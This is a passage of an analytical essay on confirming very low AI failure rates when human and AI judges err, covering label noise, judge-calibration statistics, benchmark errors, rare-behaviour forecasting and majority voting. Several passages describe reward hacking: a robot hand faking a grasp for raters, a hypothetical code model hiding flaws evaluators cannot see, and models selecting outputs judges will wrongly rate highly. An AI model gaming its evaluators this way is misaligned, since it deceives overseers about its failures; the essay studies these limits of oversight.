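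Redwood's data give a rough idea of how common hard cases are in fiction. Its labellers disagreed about 39 of every 10,000 ordinary test passages. If those were the hard cases, and judges systematically missed a failure in 1 per cent of them, the limit would be 39 failures per million. These would add to the 22 per million that Redwood estimated for its final system, since that estimate counted only injuries that labellers recognised. Both assumptions are uncertain, because some of the disagreements were probably slips on easy passages and nobody has measured how many injuries most readers would miss.

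The rarity of hard cases only helps if nobody is looking for them. An attacker can send only hard inputs, which raises the limit from one in a million to one in a hundred. An attacker who finds an input that leads to a systematically missed failure can send it repeatedly, and then nearly every output will be a failure. Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes to find each new adversarial example against the final classifier, but reusing an old one takes almost no time.

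The model can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose it drafts 1,000 outputs and returns the one it predicts judges will rate highest, and that one draft in 10,000 is a failure that judges would mistake for excellent work. About 9.5 per cent of sets of 1,000 drafts will contain such a failure, and the model will return it when they do. Selection therefore raises the rate of these failures from 0.01 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Training on ratings can have a similar effect, because it makes highly rated outputs more common whether or not they deserve their ratings.

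Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* mention that in 2017, researchers used human ratings to train a robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Another commenter imagines a model that writes code and earns a higher reward when its evaluators find fewer security flaws. Once the model is better than the evaluators at spotting flaws, it can earn the maximum reward with code that contains only flaws they cannot see.

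### Networks trained on wrong labels

Experiments confirm that neural networks can tolerate many random label errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. For images of any given digit, about 11 per cent of the labels were correct, including those right by chance, and each of the nine wrong digits received about 10 per cent. The best network still recognised 91 per cent of the digits in a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85 per cent accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

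Networks needed more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Past a certain point, more data hardly improved accuracy. An accuracy of 91 per cent means an error rate of 9 per cent, which is 90,000 times one in a million. The experiments show that random label errors do limited damage to ordinary accuracy, but the networks' error rates were far above those at issue here.

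Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows. The result holds if the label errors are random and, when there are two classes, affect fewer than half of the labels. The proof does not give the training set size needed to reach a particular error rate.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong answers, such as the digit that networks most often confuse with the right one. They added twenty noisy labels for each correct one and gradually made one wrong answer more common. Accuracy barely changed until that answer was almost as common as the correct one.

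### What the experiments imply about human judges

In Zack M. Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist called Simplicia cites the digit experiments in an argument with a pessimist called Doomimir. She accepts that systematic errors in human ratings could, in theory, teach a model to exploit its judges. But she asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small drop in performance if networks can learn digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The dialogue breaks off before Doomimir can answer, and readers continued the discussion in the comments.

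One reader answered by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, who argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that predicts their ratings well will predict the errors too. Another pointed out that Rolnick's team never let a wrong digit become more common than the correct one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, and it would presumably have fallen close to zero if the wrong digit had been more common. A third replied that often confusing one digit with another is itself a regular, describable error, and that the networks had learned to ignore it.

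Both observations fit the theory of label errors. A network can ignore a systematic error that affects a minority of the labels for each case, but it will learn one that affects the majority. The digit experiments cannot show how often most human judges are wrong about the same case, because the researchers set the error rates themselves.

The commenters also disagreed about experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation that OpenAI published in 2023. Researchers trained a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, then scored it against the correct answers. The strong model often did better than the weak one. A commenter on Doomimir's side estimated from the published charts that on language tasks the weak model was right about 60 per cent of the time, and that the strong model agreed with about 90 per cent of its right answers and about 70 per cent of its wrong ones. On those estimates,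 the strong model would have been wrong in 34 per cent of all cases, and in 28 per cent of all cases it would have given the same wrong answer as the weak model.

Other commenters objected that a student can share a mistake without having copied it, since a strong model trained on correct answers would also get some difficult questions wrong. They added that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. One thought the most worrying result was in an appendix, where the student copied many more errors if they were easy to predict. That result is directly relevant to human judges if Yudkowsky is right about the kind of errors they make. Even on the pessimistic estimate, though, the student was right 66 per cent of the time and its supervisor 60 per cent, so a model can be more accurate than its labels while still repeating most of their errors.

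A model trained on judges' labels may learn to recognise failures or to predict what the judges will say about them. The labels alone do not determine which it learns, because both give the same answer whenever the judges are right. The commenters cite a 2015 essay in which Christiano describes two systems for labelling videos. The first predicts which label a person would choose, and the second relates descriptions to videos much as a person's own brain does. If a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the first system might answer "apple".

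Simplicia expects language models to behave more like the system that understands videos, because they get most of their abilities from ordinary text, and human ratings adjust them only slightly. Doomimir's side replies that ordinary text also teaches a model how people make mistakes. One commenter suggests that developers could stop training before the model learns its judges' errors, but expects that performance would then level off. The theorems on label errors do not settle these predictions about how networks learn.

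Another difficulty is that many experiments use the same kind of judge for training and testing. Simplicia cites Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a language model to write summaries that would score well with a second model trained to predict human preferences. As they let the summariser move further from its original behaviour, people at first preferred its summaries, then liked them less and less. Simplicia takes this as a sign that researchers can notice and correct over-optimisation. The reply in the comments is that people also judged the final summaries, so the experiment could not have revealed any flaw that people consistently overlook. The weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew the correct answers, though they had to use a weak model's errors in place of human ones.

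### Fitting wrong labels exactly

A network can match every wrong label in its training data and still be accurate on average. It only has to be wrong on inputs very close to each mislabelled example, and these may make up very few of the inputs it later receives. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, showed that such a network is vulnerable to attack. They studied adversarial risk, the share of inputs that an attacker can change slightly to make the classifier give the wrong answer.

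Their theorem applies to any classifier that fits every training label exactly. It considers a region that contains a share μ of all inputs and can be covered by *N* balls, each with half the radius within which the attacker can move an input. With a label error rate of η and at least (8*N*/μη) × log(2*N*/δ) training examples, the adversarial risk is at least μ/4 with probability 1 − δ. This is because, with this many examples, enough of the balls are likely to contain a mislabelled example. The classifier gets that example wrong, and the attacker can move any input in the same ball to it.

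For handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the theorem would require around 10 to the power of 784 examples, whereas earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement cannot be much lower for classifiers in general. They conjecture that real networks are more vulnerable than the theorem implies because of the shapes of the boundaries these networks tend to draw between classes.

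Random label errors are almost as harmful as deliberate ones when a model faces an attacker. Labels flipped at random create at least half the adversarial risk that an adversary could create by choosing which labels to flip, if the attacker may change inputs by twice as much and the training set is somewhat larger. So random errors that leave average accuracy intact can still create substantial adversarial risk.

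A developer can avoid this by not fitting every label, and Paleka and Sanyal cite evidence that adversarial training tends not to memorise wrong labels. But adversarial training can also introduce wrong labels. Researchers usually give an altered image the same label as the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that the alteration may have changed what the image shows, or made it ambiguous. They argue that the resulting label errors explain why networks often become easier to attack if adversarial training continues for too long.

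Redwood avoided this by having people relabel its altered passages. If it had assumed that every GPT-3 paraphrase kept the original injury, almost four in five of the resulting labels would have contradicted the human ones.

Human labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit two sets of photographs exactly, using labels that three people had chosen by majority vote. About 9 per cent of the labels in one set and 40 per cent in the other were wrong. On both sets, networks trained on the human labels were harder to attack than networks trained on labels with the same number of random errors. On the set with 9 per cent errors, they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels.

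The proposed explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. An unusual image has few others near it, so a wrong label there affects few of the inputs that an attacker might start from. This keeps the average risk low, but the wrong labels are concentrated on rare cases, where a developer aiming for one failure in a million most needs correct labels.

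## Can a failure rate below the judges' error rate be confirmed?

A developer whose model fails less than once in a million outputs still has to show that it does. The obvious way is to have judges label a random sample of outputs, then count the failures. The kind of mistakes the judges make determines how large the sample must be and whether any sample is large enough.

### Testing with a perfect judge

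Suppose the judge never errs. If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *n* × *r* is about 3. A developer who examines *n* outputs and finds no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To confirm a failure rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million outputs with no failures.

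If the judge finds one failure, the developer needs about 4.7 million outputs to support the same claim, and two failures raise the number to 6.3 million. A model that meets the target can still fail the test. If it fails once in two million outputs, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3 million without a failure, and the chance rises to 74 per cent if it fails once in ten million.

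Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot practically establish the failure rates expected of the most critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of flight. Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a developer can generate 3 million outputs quickly by running many copies at once. The main cost is judging them. At the roughly 33 cents a label that Redwood Research reported in 2022, 3 million labels would cost about $1 million. A developer with a perfect judge could therefore afford to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

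### Adding the judge's errors

Now let the judge make mistakes. Call the chance that the judge flags a failure *s*, and the chance that the judge wrongly flags an acceptable output *f*. The share of outputs that the judge flags is then:

flagged share = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. A developer who knows *s* and *f* can solve for the failure rate:

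*r* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a model fails once in a million outputs, and a judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable outputs, the judge will flag 1.000089 per cent of the model's outputs. The same judge would flag exactly 1 per cent of outputs from a model that never fails. To tell the two models apart, the developer has to detect a difference of less than one flag per million outputs.

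Chance alone can easily produce a difference that small. In a sample of 12.5 billion outputs, the judge would flag about 125 million from the perfect model and about 11,000 more from the other model. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 11,000 from sample to sample, so the difference is about one standard error. That is weak evidence that the models differ, since a perfect model would exceed its expected count by that much about 16 per cent of the time. At 33 cents each, labels for a sample of this size would cost more than $4 billion.

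The number of labels depends mostly on the false alarm rate. The table gives the number at which the difference equals one standard error, for a judge who catches 90 per cent of failures.

| False alarm rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 1.2 billion |
| 0.01% | 125 million |
| One in a million | 2.3 million |
| None | 1.1 million |

Confirming a target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many labels with a perfect judge, but a hundred times as many with a judge who raises far more false alarms than the model has failures. The judge who needs 12.5 billion labels for a target of one in a million needs only about 1.3 million for a target of one in ten thousand.

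These figures assume that the developer knows the false alarm rate exactly. If the developer believes it is 1 per cent when it is really 1.01 per cent, the formula will give a perfect model a failure rate of 112 in a million. To distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in a million, the developer would have to know the false alarm rate to within about one part in 11,000. Even a slight change in a judge's caution from day to day would make the estimate too inaccurate for this.

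The developer could measure the false alarm rate by giving judges outputs known to be acceptable. The necessary precision would require another 12.5 billion outputs, and someone would have to establish without error that each one is acceptable. If the developer just assumed that a new sample of the model's outputs was acceptable, judges would flag the same share of it as of the test sample, and the formula would return a failure rate of zero for any model. Passages written to be harmless would avoid this problem, but they would have to provoke false alarms exactly as often as the model's own outputs do.

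### Why misses matter more than false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the developer counts flags without checking them, but someone can re-examine the flagged outputs. A judge with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent will flag about 30,000 of 3 million outputs, and perhaps three of those will be real failures. Re-examining 30,000 outputs, in stages if necessary, takes far less work than labelling billions. If the re-examination correctly identifies every false alarm, the developer has a count of confirmed failures and no longer needs to know the false alarm rate.

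Misses are harder to correct because they are mixed in with the 2.97 million outputs that the judge accepted. If they are random, however, even a very careless judge can confirm a very low failure rate by checking more outputs. Each failure in the sample still has a chance *s* of being caught, so a sample of *n* outputs with no confirmed failures supports a failure rate below about 3/(*n* × *s*). A judge who catches 90 per cent of failures needs 3.3 million outputs instead of 3 million. One who catches half needs 6 million, and one who catches a tenth needs 30 million.

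The developer also needs only a rough value for *s*. Overestimating it by a tenth makes the limit on the failure rate about a tenth too low, which hardly matters when the developer only needs the rate to within an order of magnitude. To estimate *s*, the developer can plant a hundred known failures in the sample and count how many the judges catch. The main risk is that the planted failures are easier to spot than the ones that survived training. If judges catch 90 per cent of the planted failures but only 10 per cent of the real ones, the limit will be a ninth of what it should be.

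When judges systematically miss one kind of failure, a larger sample does not reveal it. Suppose a story model produces two kinds of failure: open violence, which judges usually notice, and implied deaths, which none of them notices. A sample of 3.3 million outputs with no confirmed failures limits the rate of open violence to about one in a million, but it sets no limit on the rate of implied deaths. If implied deaths occurred once in every thousand outputs, the judges would have accepted all 3,300 in the sample.

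Most hard cases probably fall between these extremes. If one judge in a hundred would notice a certain kind of failure, a developer could still show that its rate is at most one in a million, but would need to have 300 million outputs judged.

A better judge could look for hidden failures among the outputs that the others accepted, but the rule of three applies to this judge too. Finding no failures in 3,000 accepted outputs would rule out only hidden failure rates above one in a thousand. To rule out rates above one in a million, the better judge would have to read about 3 million outputs, as many as the original test required, so the ordinary judges would have saved this person almost no work.

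Developers can confirm a failure rate far below their judges' false alarm rate by rechecking flagged outputs, and one far below the judges' random miss rate by examining more outputs. The usual claim that they cannot confirm a failure rate below the judges' error rate is therefore too broad. However, they cannot confirm that the failure rate is lower than the rate of failures that every available judge would miss.

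### Statistical corrections for imperfect judges

The Rogan-Gladen estimator has returned to use because developers now often have a language model judge another model's answers. The AI judge labels a large test set. People label a smaller calibration set, which the developer uses to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both sets. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated failure rate is approximately:

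[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*b*] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the flagged share and *n* the size of the test set. The calibration set contains *a* failures and *b* acceptable outputs.

In the formula, uncertainty about *s* counts for very little when failures are this rare, because *r*² is one in a trillion. With only 100 known failures in the calibration set, it adds an error of about 3 per cent of the failure rate. Uncertainty about *f*, however, counts almost in full. For the judge in the earlier example, the calibration set would need about 12.5 billion acceptable outputs to reduce this part of the error to one in a million. An AI judge can label a very large test set cheaply, which makes the first term negligible but doesn't reduce the last.

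Lee and colleagues tested the method on much higher failure rates. In simulations, they varied a model's accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. The simulated judge recognised 70 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones. The test set had 1,000 answers and the calibration set had 200. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, while intervals based on the raw scores almost never did. The team also estimated how often users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, preferred each of six models, and the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The method is useful for removing a large bias from a win rate, but intervals this wide cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million, which is 0.0001 per cent.

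They also worked out when an AI judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly on the test. If the failure rate is one in a million and the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, the judge must be wrong in no more than about one in a million cases to give the more precise estimate. Developers with a judge that accurate would have little need for the correction.

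*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can test, before releasing a model, whether its failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The developer calculates the share of outputs that the AI judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the threshold, then lowers this share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than this. The method is designed to pass an unsafe model no more than about 5 per cent of the time.

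Their synthetic example uses a failure-rate threshold of 25 per cent, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels. Suppose a developer keeps samples of about that size but lowers the threshold to one in a million, and the judge flags one of 100 acceptable calibration outputs. The cut-off for the share of outputs flagged is then about −0.6 per cent, so no model can pass. This is the right result, because so little data cannot show that a failure rate is below one in a million. The calibration set would need about 34 billion acceptable outputs to give a perfect model even a 50 per cent chance of passing.

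The calibration set also needs some failures, and 100 random outputs from such a model would almost certainly contain none. The developer would then have no estimate of how many failures the judge catches. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. Like Lee and colleagues, they treat the human labels as correct, but note that any bias in those labels also biases the certificate.

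Both methods require the AI judge to make errors at the same rate on the test set as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the rates differ. It measures a judge's quality as *J*, or *s* − *f* in the notation used here, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/*J*², so a poor judge makes the estimate very unstable.

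The same judge can have a different *J* for each model it assesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was about 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler showed that reusing one model's calibration for another can make the less accurate model appear better, with a confidence interval that seems to rule out the truth. In some of his simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

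This problem is likely when developers compare versions of a model during adversarial training, because the kind of borderline output changes and judges may raise more false alarms on one version than another. If the false alarm rate rose from 1 to 1.01 per cent and the developer kept the old calibration, the newer model would appear to have 112 more failures per million outputs. A high *J* does not prevent this error. The judge in the earlier example has a *J* of 0.89, higher than any that Fiedler reports for Mistral Large or Gemma 4 31B on biology and mathematics questions.

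### When the human labels are wrong too

The corrections above use human labels to measure an AI judge's errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the human labels also contain errors. The same formula corrects for these errors if the developer knows how often they occur. If the developer has to estimate their rates from a set of cases with established answers, the uncertainty in those estimates carries through to the final result. Labelling more of the model's outputs cannot reduce that uncertainty, because it depends on the number of cases with established answers.

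If nobody knows how often the judges err, one label per output generally isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy. If judges flag 1 per cent of outputs, the model could be perfect and the flags false alarms, or the judges could be accurate and the model could fail one time in a hundred. Repeated or expert judgments can help distinguish these explanations, as long as they don't contain the same mistakes.

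Human errors also distort the calibration of an AI judge. If people label a failure acceptable and the AI judge does the same, the developer will count the AI judge as correct. Choi and colleagues give a correction for this, but it assumes that, for a given true answer, the AI judge's errors are independent of the human ones. That assumption is least plausible for systematic misses, because an AI judge that learned from human labels may, for example, overlook an implied death for the same reason people do.

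Their experiments also show that an AI judge can be accurate and still save little human work. They had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known solutions, giving 56 pairs of model and judge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, only six pairs needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than a direct human test of the same precision would have needed. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would have taken about four times as many human labels as testing GPT-5.5 directly.

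Overall accuracy is misleading here because a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything. For a model that fails once in a million outputs, a judge that accepts every output is right 99.9999 per cent of the time and detects no failures. At this failure rate, Choi and colleagues' formula for comparing AI judges with direct testing implies that a judge with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would require about 12,500 times as many human labels as direct testing. The comparison assumes that human labels are perfect and that nobody rechecks the outputs the judge flags.

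These methods reduce the bias that an AI judge adds to an estimate, but they all need a set of more trustworthy answers to measure that bias against. At failure rates near one in a million, that set would have to be enormous or the judge almost perfect. None of the methods was designed for rates that low, and this weakness is no reason to reject them for ordinary evaluation.

### Benchmarks in which label errors hid failures

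Label errors can also lead developers to ignore real failures. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with answers, and it often contains wrong answers or unclear questions. Once models score around 95 per cent, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on the benchmark and move on to a harder one. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen such benchmarks to check whether this was justified.

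They gave each question to several language models and inspected every case in which at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They corrected official answers that were wrong and usually removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one arithmetic problem began with ten market stalls and later referred to "each of the twenty stalls". They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, more than half of them from a benchmark of questions about photographs. They removed 26 of the 300 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, and corrected the answer to one.

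Label errors and bad questions accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures on most of the benchmarks, so the researchers who had blamed the benchmarks were partly right. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the models available in early 2025 got every question right. Most of the models failed to identify "it" as the coffee in a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink".

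Some of these failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models gave the first event more than 85 per cent of the time. A developer who had dismissed the last few per cent as noise would have missed this. A consistent mistake on one kind of question is more worrying than the same number of scattered errors, because a user who often asks that kind of question will run into it constantly.

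Like rechecking flagged outputs, the cleaning process could not catch a wrong official answer that every model agreed with, because nobody inspected those questions. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe the number of errors they found as a lower bound. Questions with established answers are valuable, but the cleaned benchmarks contain only 3,000 in total. By the rule of three, a model that answered all of them correctly would have shown an error rate below one in a thousand on similar questions. Since the team removed ambiguous questions, even a perfect score would give no evidence about how a model handles ambiguity.

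### Forecasting failures instead of waiting for them

Random testing wastes labels when nearly every output is harmless. A developer can use fewer by concentrating on suspicious outputs, such as those a classifier scores as high risk. Suppose this group makes up 1 per cent of all outputs. If a perfect judge reads 30,000 of them and finds no failures, the group can contribute at most about one failure per million outputs overall. But the developer still has to show that the other 99 per cent contain almost no failures, which takes about 3 million more labels unless there is independent reason to trust the classifier.

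In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produces a safe answer on the first attempt might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth. The team call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability shows how close a query came to causing a failure, which a single safe answer cannot show.

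The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. The researchers give each query a score of −log(−log *p*), which rises with its elicitation probability *p*. By extreme value theory, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should decline roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. For example, they can use 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be.

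To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With four models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for misuse when they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000. Some errors were large, and the average over all the main tests was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted all the scores.

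These predictions are useful for planning, but they are weaker than a confidence limit. The method extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude in these tests. It doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, which Jones and colleagues list as future work, and it assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contained. If a forecast of one failure in ten million were too low by a factor of ten, the true rate would be one in a million.

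The forecasts also depend on a rule for recognising the behaviour. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the researchers measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without a human judge. They note that the sentence test misses correct instructions worded differently. In later experiments, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. This rule would count a warning containing the keyword as a failure but miss instructions that left it out. For other behaviour, such as power-seeking, they used multiple-choice questions with a designated bad answer.

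Replacing the keyword with human judges would bring back both kinds of label error. Suppose judges read 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, which takes 100,000 labels instead of 3 million, and wrongly flag 1 per cent of acceptable answers at random. Even if every answer were harmless, about 18 queries would get four or more false alarms. These queries would fill the top ten places with apparent elicitation probabilities of at least 4 per cent, so the forecast would rest entirely on the judges' mistakes. Rechecking the roughly 1,000 flagged answers would solve this. But if the judges never recognise a certain kind of failure, the queries that cause it will appear to have an elicitation probability of zero, and the forecast will have no trend to extend.

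Another approach is to divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest adapting one such method, multilevel splitting, to measure very low failure rates. The developer would need a score that rises as an output gets closer to being a failure. If one output in ten passes the first level, and one in ten of those passes each level after that, one in a million passes all six levels. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest sample. But someone still has to decide whether the outputs at the last level are failures, and any failure with a low score will be excluded at an early level.

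A developer could also search directly for failures by optimising the queries or training the model to misbehave. A successful search makes false alarms less of a problem. If one candidate in ten is a real failure, ten of every eleven flags from a judge with a 1 per cent false alarm rate and a 90 per cent detection rate will be correct. If only one candidate in a million were a real failure, about one of the same judge's flags in eleven thousand would be correct.

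It is hard to relate the results of such a search to the failure rate. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures so unusual that no user would trigger them, and can miss others because it searched in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a failure if there were one. The search also tends to move away from failures that the judge misses, as the adversary does in Christiano's game.

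## Does having several people judge each case remove the errors?

If one judge's labels are unreliable, a developer can collect several labels for each output and use the majority label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet. His 1785 theorem implies that if each juror is right more than half the time and jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and a large enough jury is almost certain to. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives a version for paid labellers, who need only be better than chance on average.

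### Voting when errors are independent

Suppose an odd number of judges, *n*, label a case, and each is wrong with probability *e*. The majority is wrong if more than half of them are:

majority error = sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *e*ᵏ × (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of judges who are wrong, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. With three judges and an error rate of 1 per cent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and all three with probability 0.01³. The probability that at least two are wrong is therefore about 3 in 10,000.

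| Judges | Majority errors per million cases, if each judge errs 1% of the time | If each judge errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 8,560 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 2,730 |
| 15 | Under 0.001 | 34 |
| 21 | Under 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 23 | Under 0.001 | 0.47 |

To get below one error in a million, a developer needs seven judges per case if each judge is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is more realistic for hard cases, the developer needs 23. Using 23 judges is expensive but possible. At about 33 cents a label, 23 labels for each of Redwood's 4,904 training rewrites would have cost about $38,000.

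Voting in stages takes fewer labels than having three people judge every case. If two judges agree, a third cannot change the majority, so the developer needs a third label only when the first two differ. Redwood labelled its ordinary test set this way and needed a third opinion on only 391 of 100,033 passages. This gave it at least the reliability of a three-judge vote with barely more than two labels per passage, assuming that the third judge was as good as the others.

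If errors were independent, a developer could use voting to make labels almost as accurate as the target requires. But training can also average out independent errors, given enough data. Voting helps most when data are scarce or when each label has to be right, as in a test set.

### When judges make the same mistake

If one error in twenty is systematic, meaning that every judge makes it on the same case, then a label error rate of 1 per cent includes systematic errors on 5 cases in 10,000, which no number of votes will correct. Three judges bring the majority's error rate down to about 7.7 in 10,000 and five bring it to about 5.1, after which more judges make almost no difference. To reach a majority error rate of one in a million, at most one error in 10,000 could be systematic.

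Majority voting makes errors more likely on a case that most judges get wrong. If 60 per cent of judges miss a certain failure, a majority of three will miss it 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 about 85 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Suppose one case in a hundred is like this and judges never err on the others. A single judge will then be wrong on 0.6 per cent of all cases, while a very large panel will be wrong on nearly 1 per cent.

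Judges can make the same mistakes without ever speaking to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes will still be correlated if they have the same evidence, concepts or working conditions. Labelling projects have at least three such common causes:

- **Instructions.** Redwood's rules counted an injury only if it had started by the end of the new sentence. If a character swallowed a slow poison, every labeller who followed the rules would pass the sentence, even if the developer would have wanted it blocked.
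- **Missing knowledge.** If few people know that a plant is deadly, most judges will see nothing wrong with a recipe that includes it.
- **Misleading text.** A passage written to hide an injury from a classifier may hide it from most readers too.

These common causes make it hard to meet both conditions of Condorcet's theorem at once. Judges' errors are independent only when the common causes are held fixed, for example by looking at a single passage under one set of instructions. But on some passages most judges will then be wrong, which violates his other condition. The Encyclopedia describes a revised theorem that allows for this. Under this version, larger groups still do better if misleading cases are no more common than equally helpful ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100 per cent. The limit is the share of cases on which the common causes favour the right answer, plus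 half of those on which they favour neither answer.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote still converges on the right answer when judges' errors are correlated, as long as common causes never leave most judges wrong, although it takes more judges. According to the paper, a vote of *n* judges is as stable as a vote of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent judges, where γ is the correlation between two judges' errors. This number never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a vote of a thousand judges is about as stable as a vote of ten independent ones.

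### How strongly are errors correlated?

To measure shared errors, researchers need many attempts at the same problem and a trusted set of answers. Software engineers have studied shared errors because some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and use the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

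Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

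The published counts also indicate how well voting would have worked. In a randomly chosen group of three programs, at least two would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program. Voting would therefore have prevented most failures, but if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on only about one case in a million.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie in a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. They suggested, among other explanations, that testing catches most of the unusual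 mistakes and leaves the common ones. If auditing labels has the same effect, it will lower the label error rate but make a larger share of the remaining errors systematic.

Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small application and did not claim that voting never works.

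Cohen's kappa can measure the same effect in people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses it to compare how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

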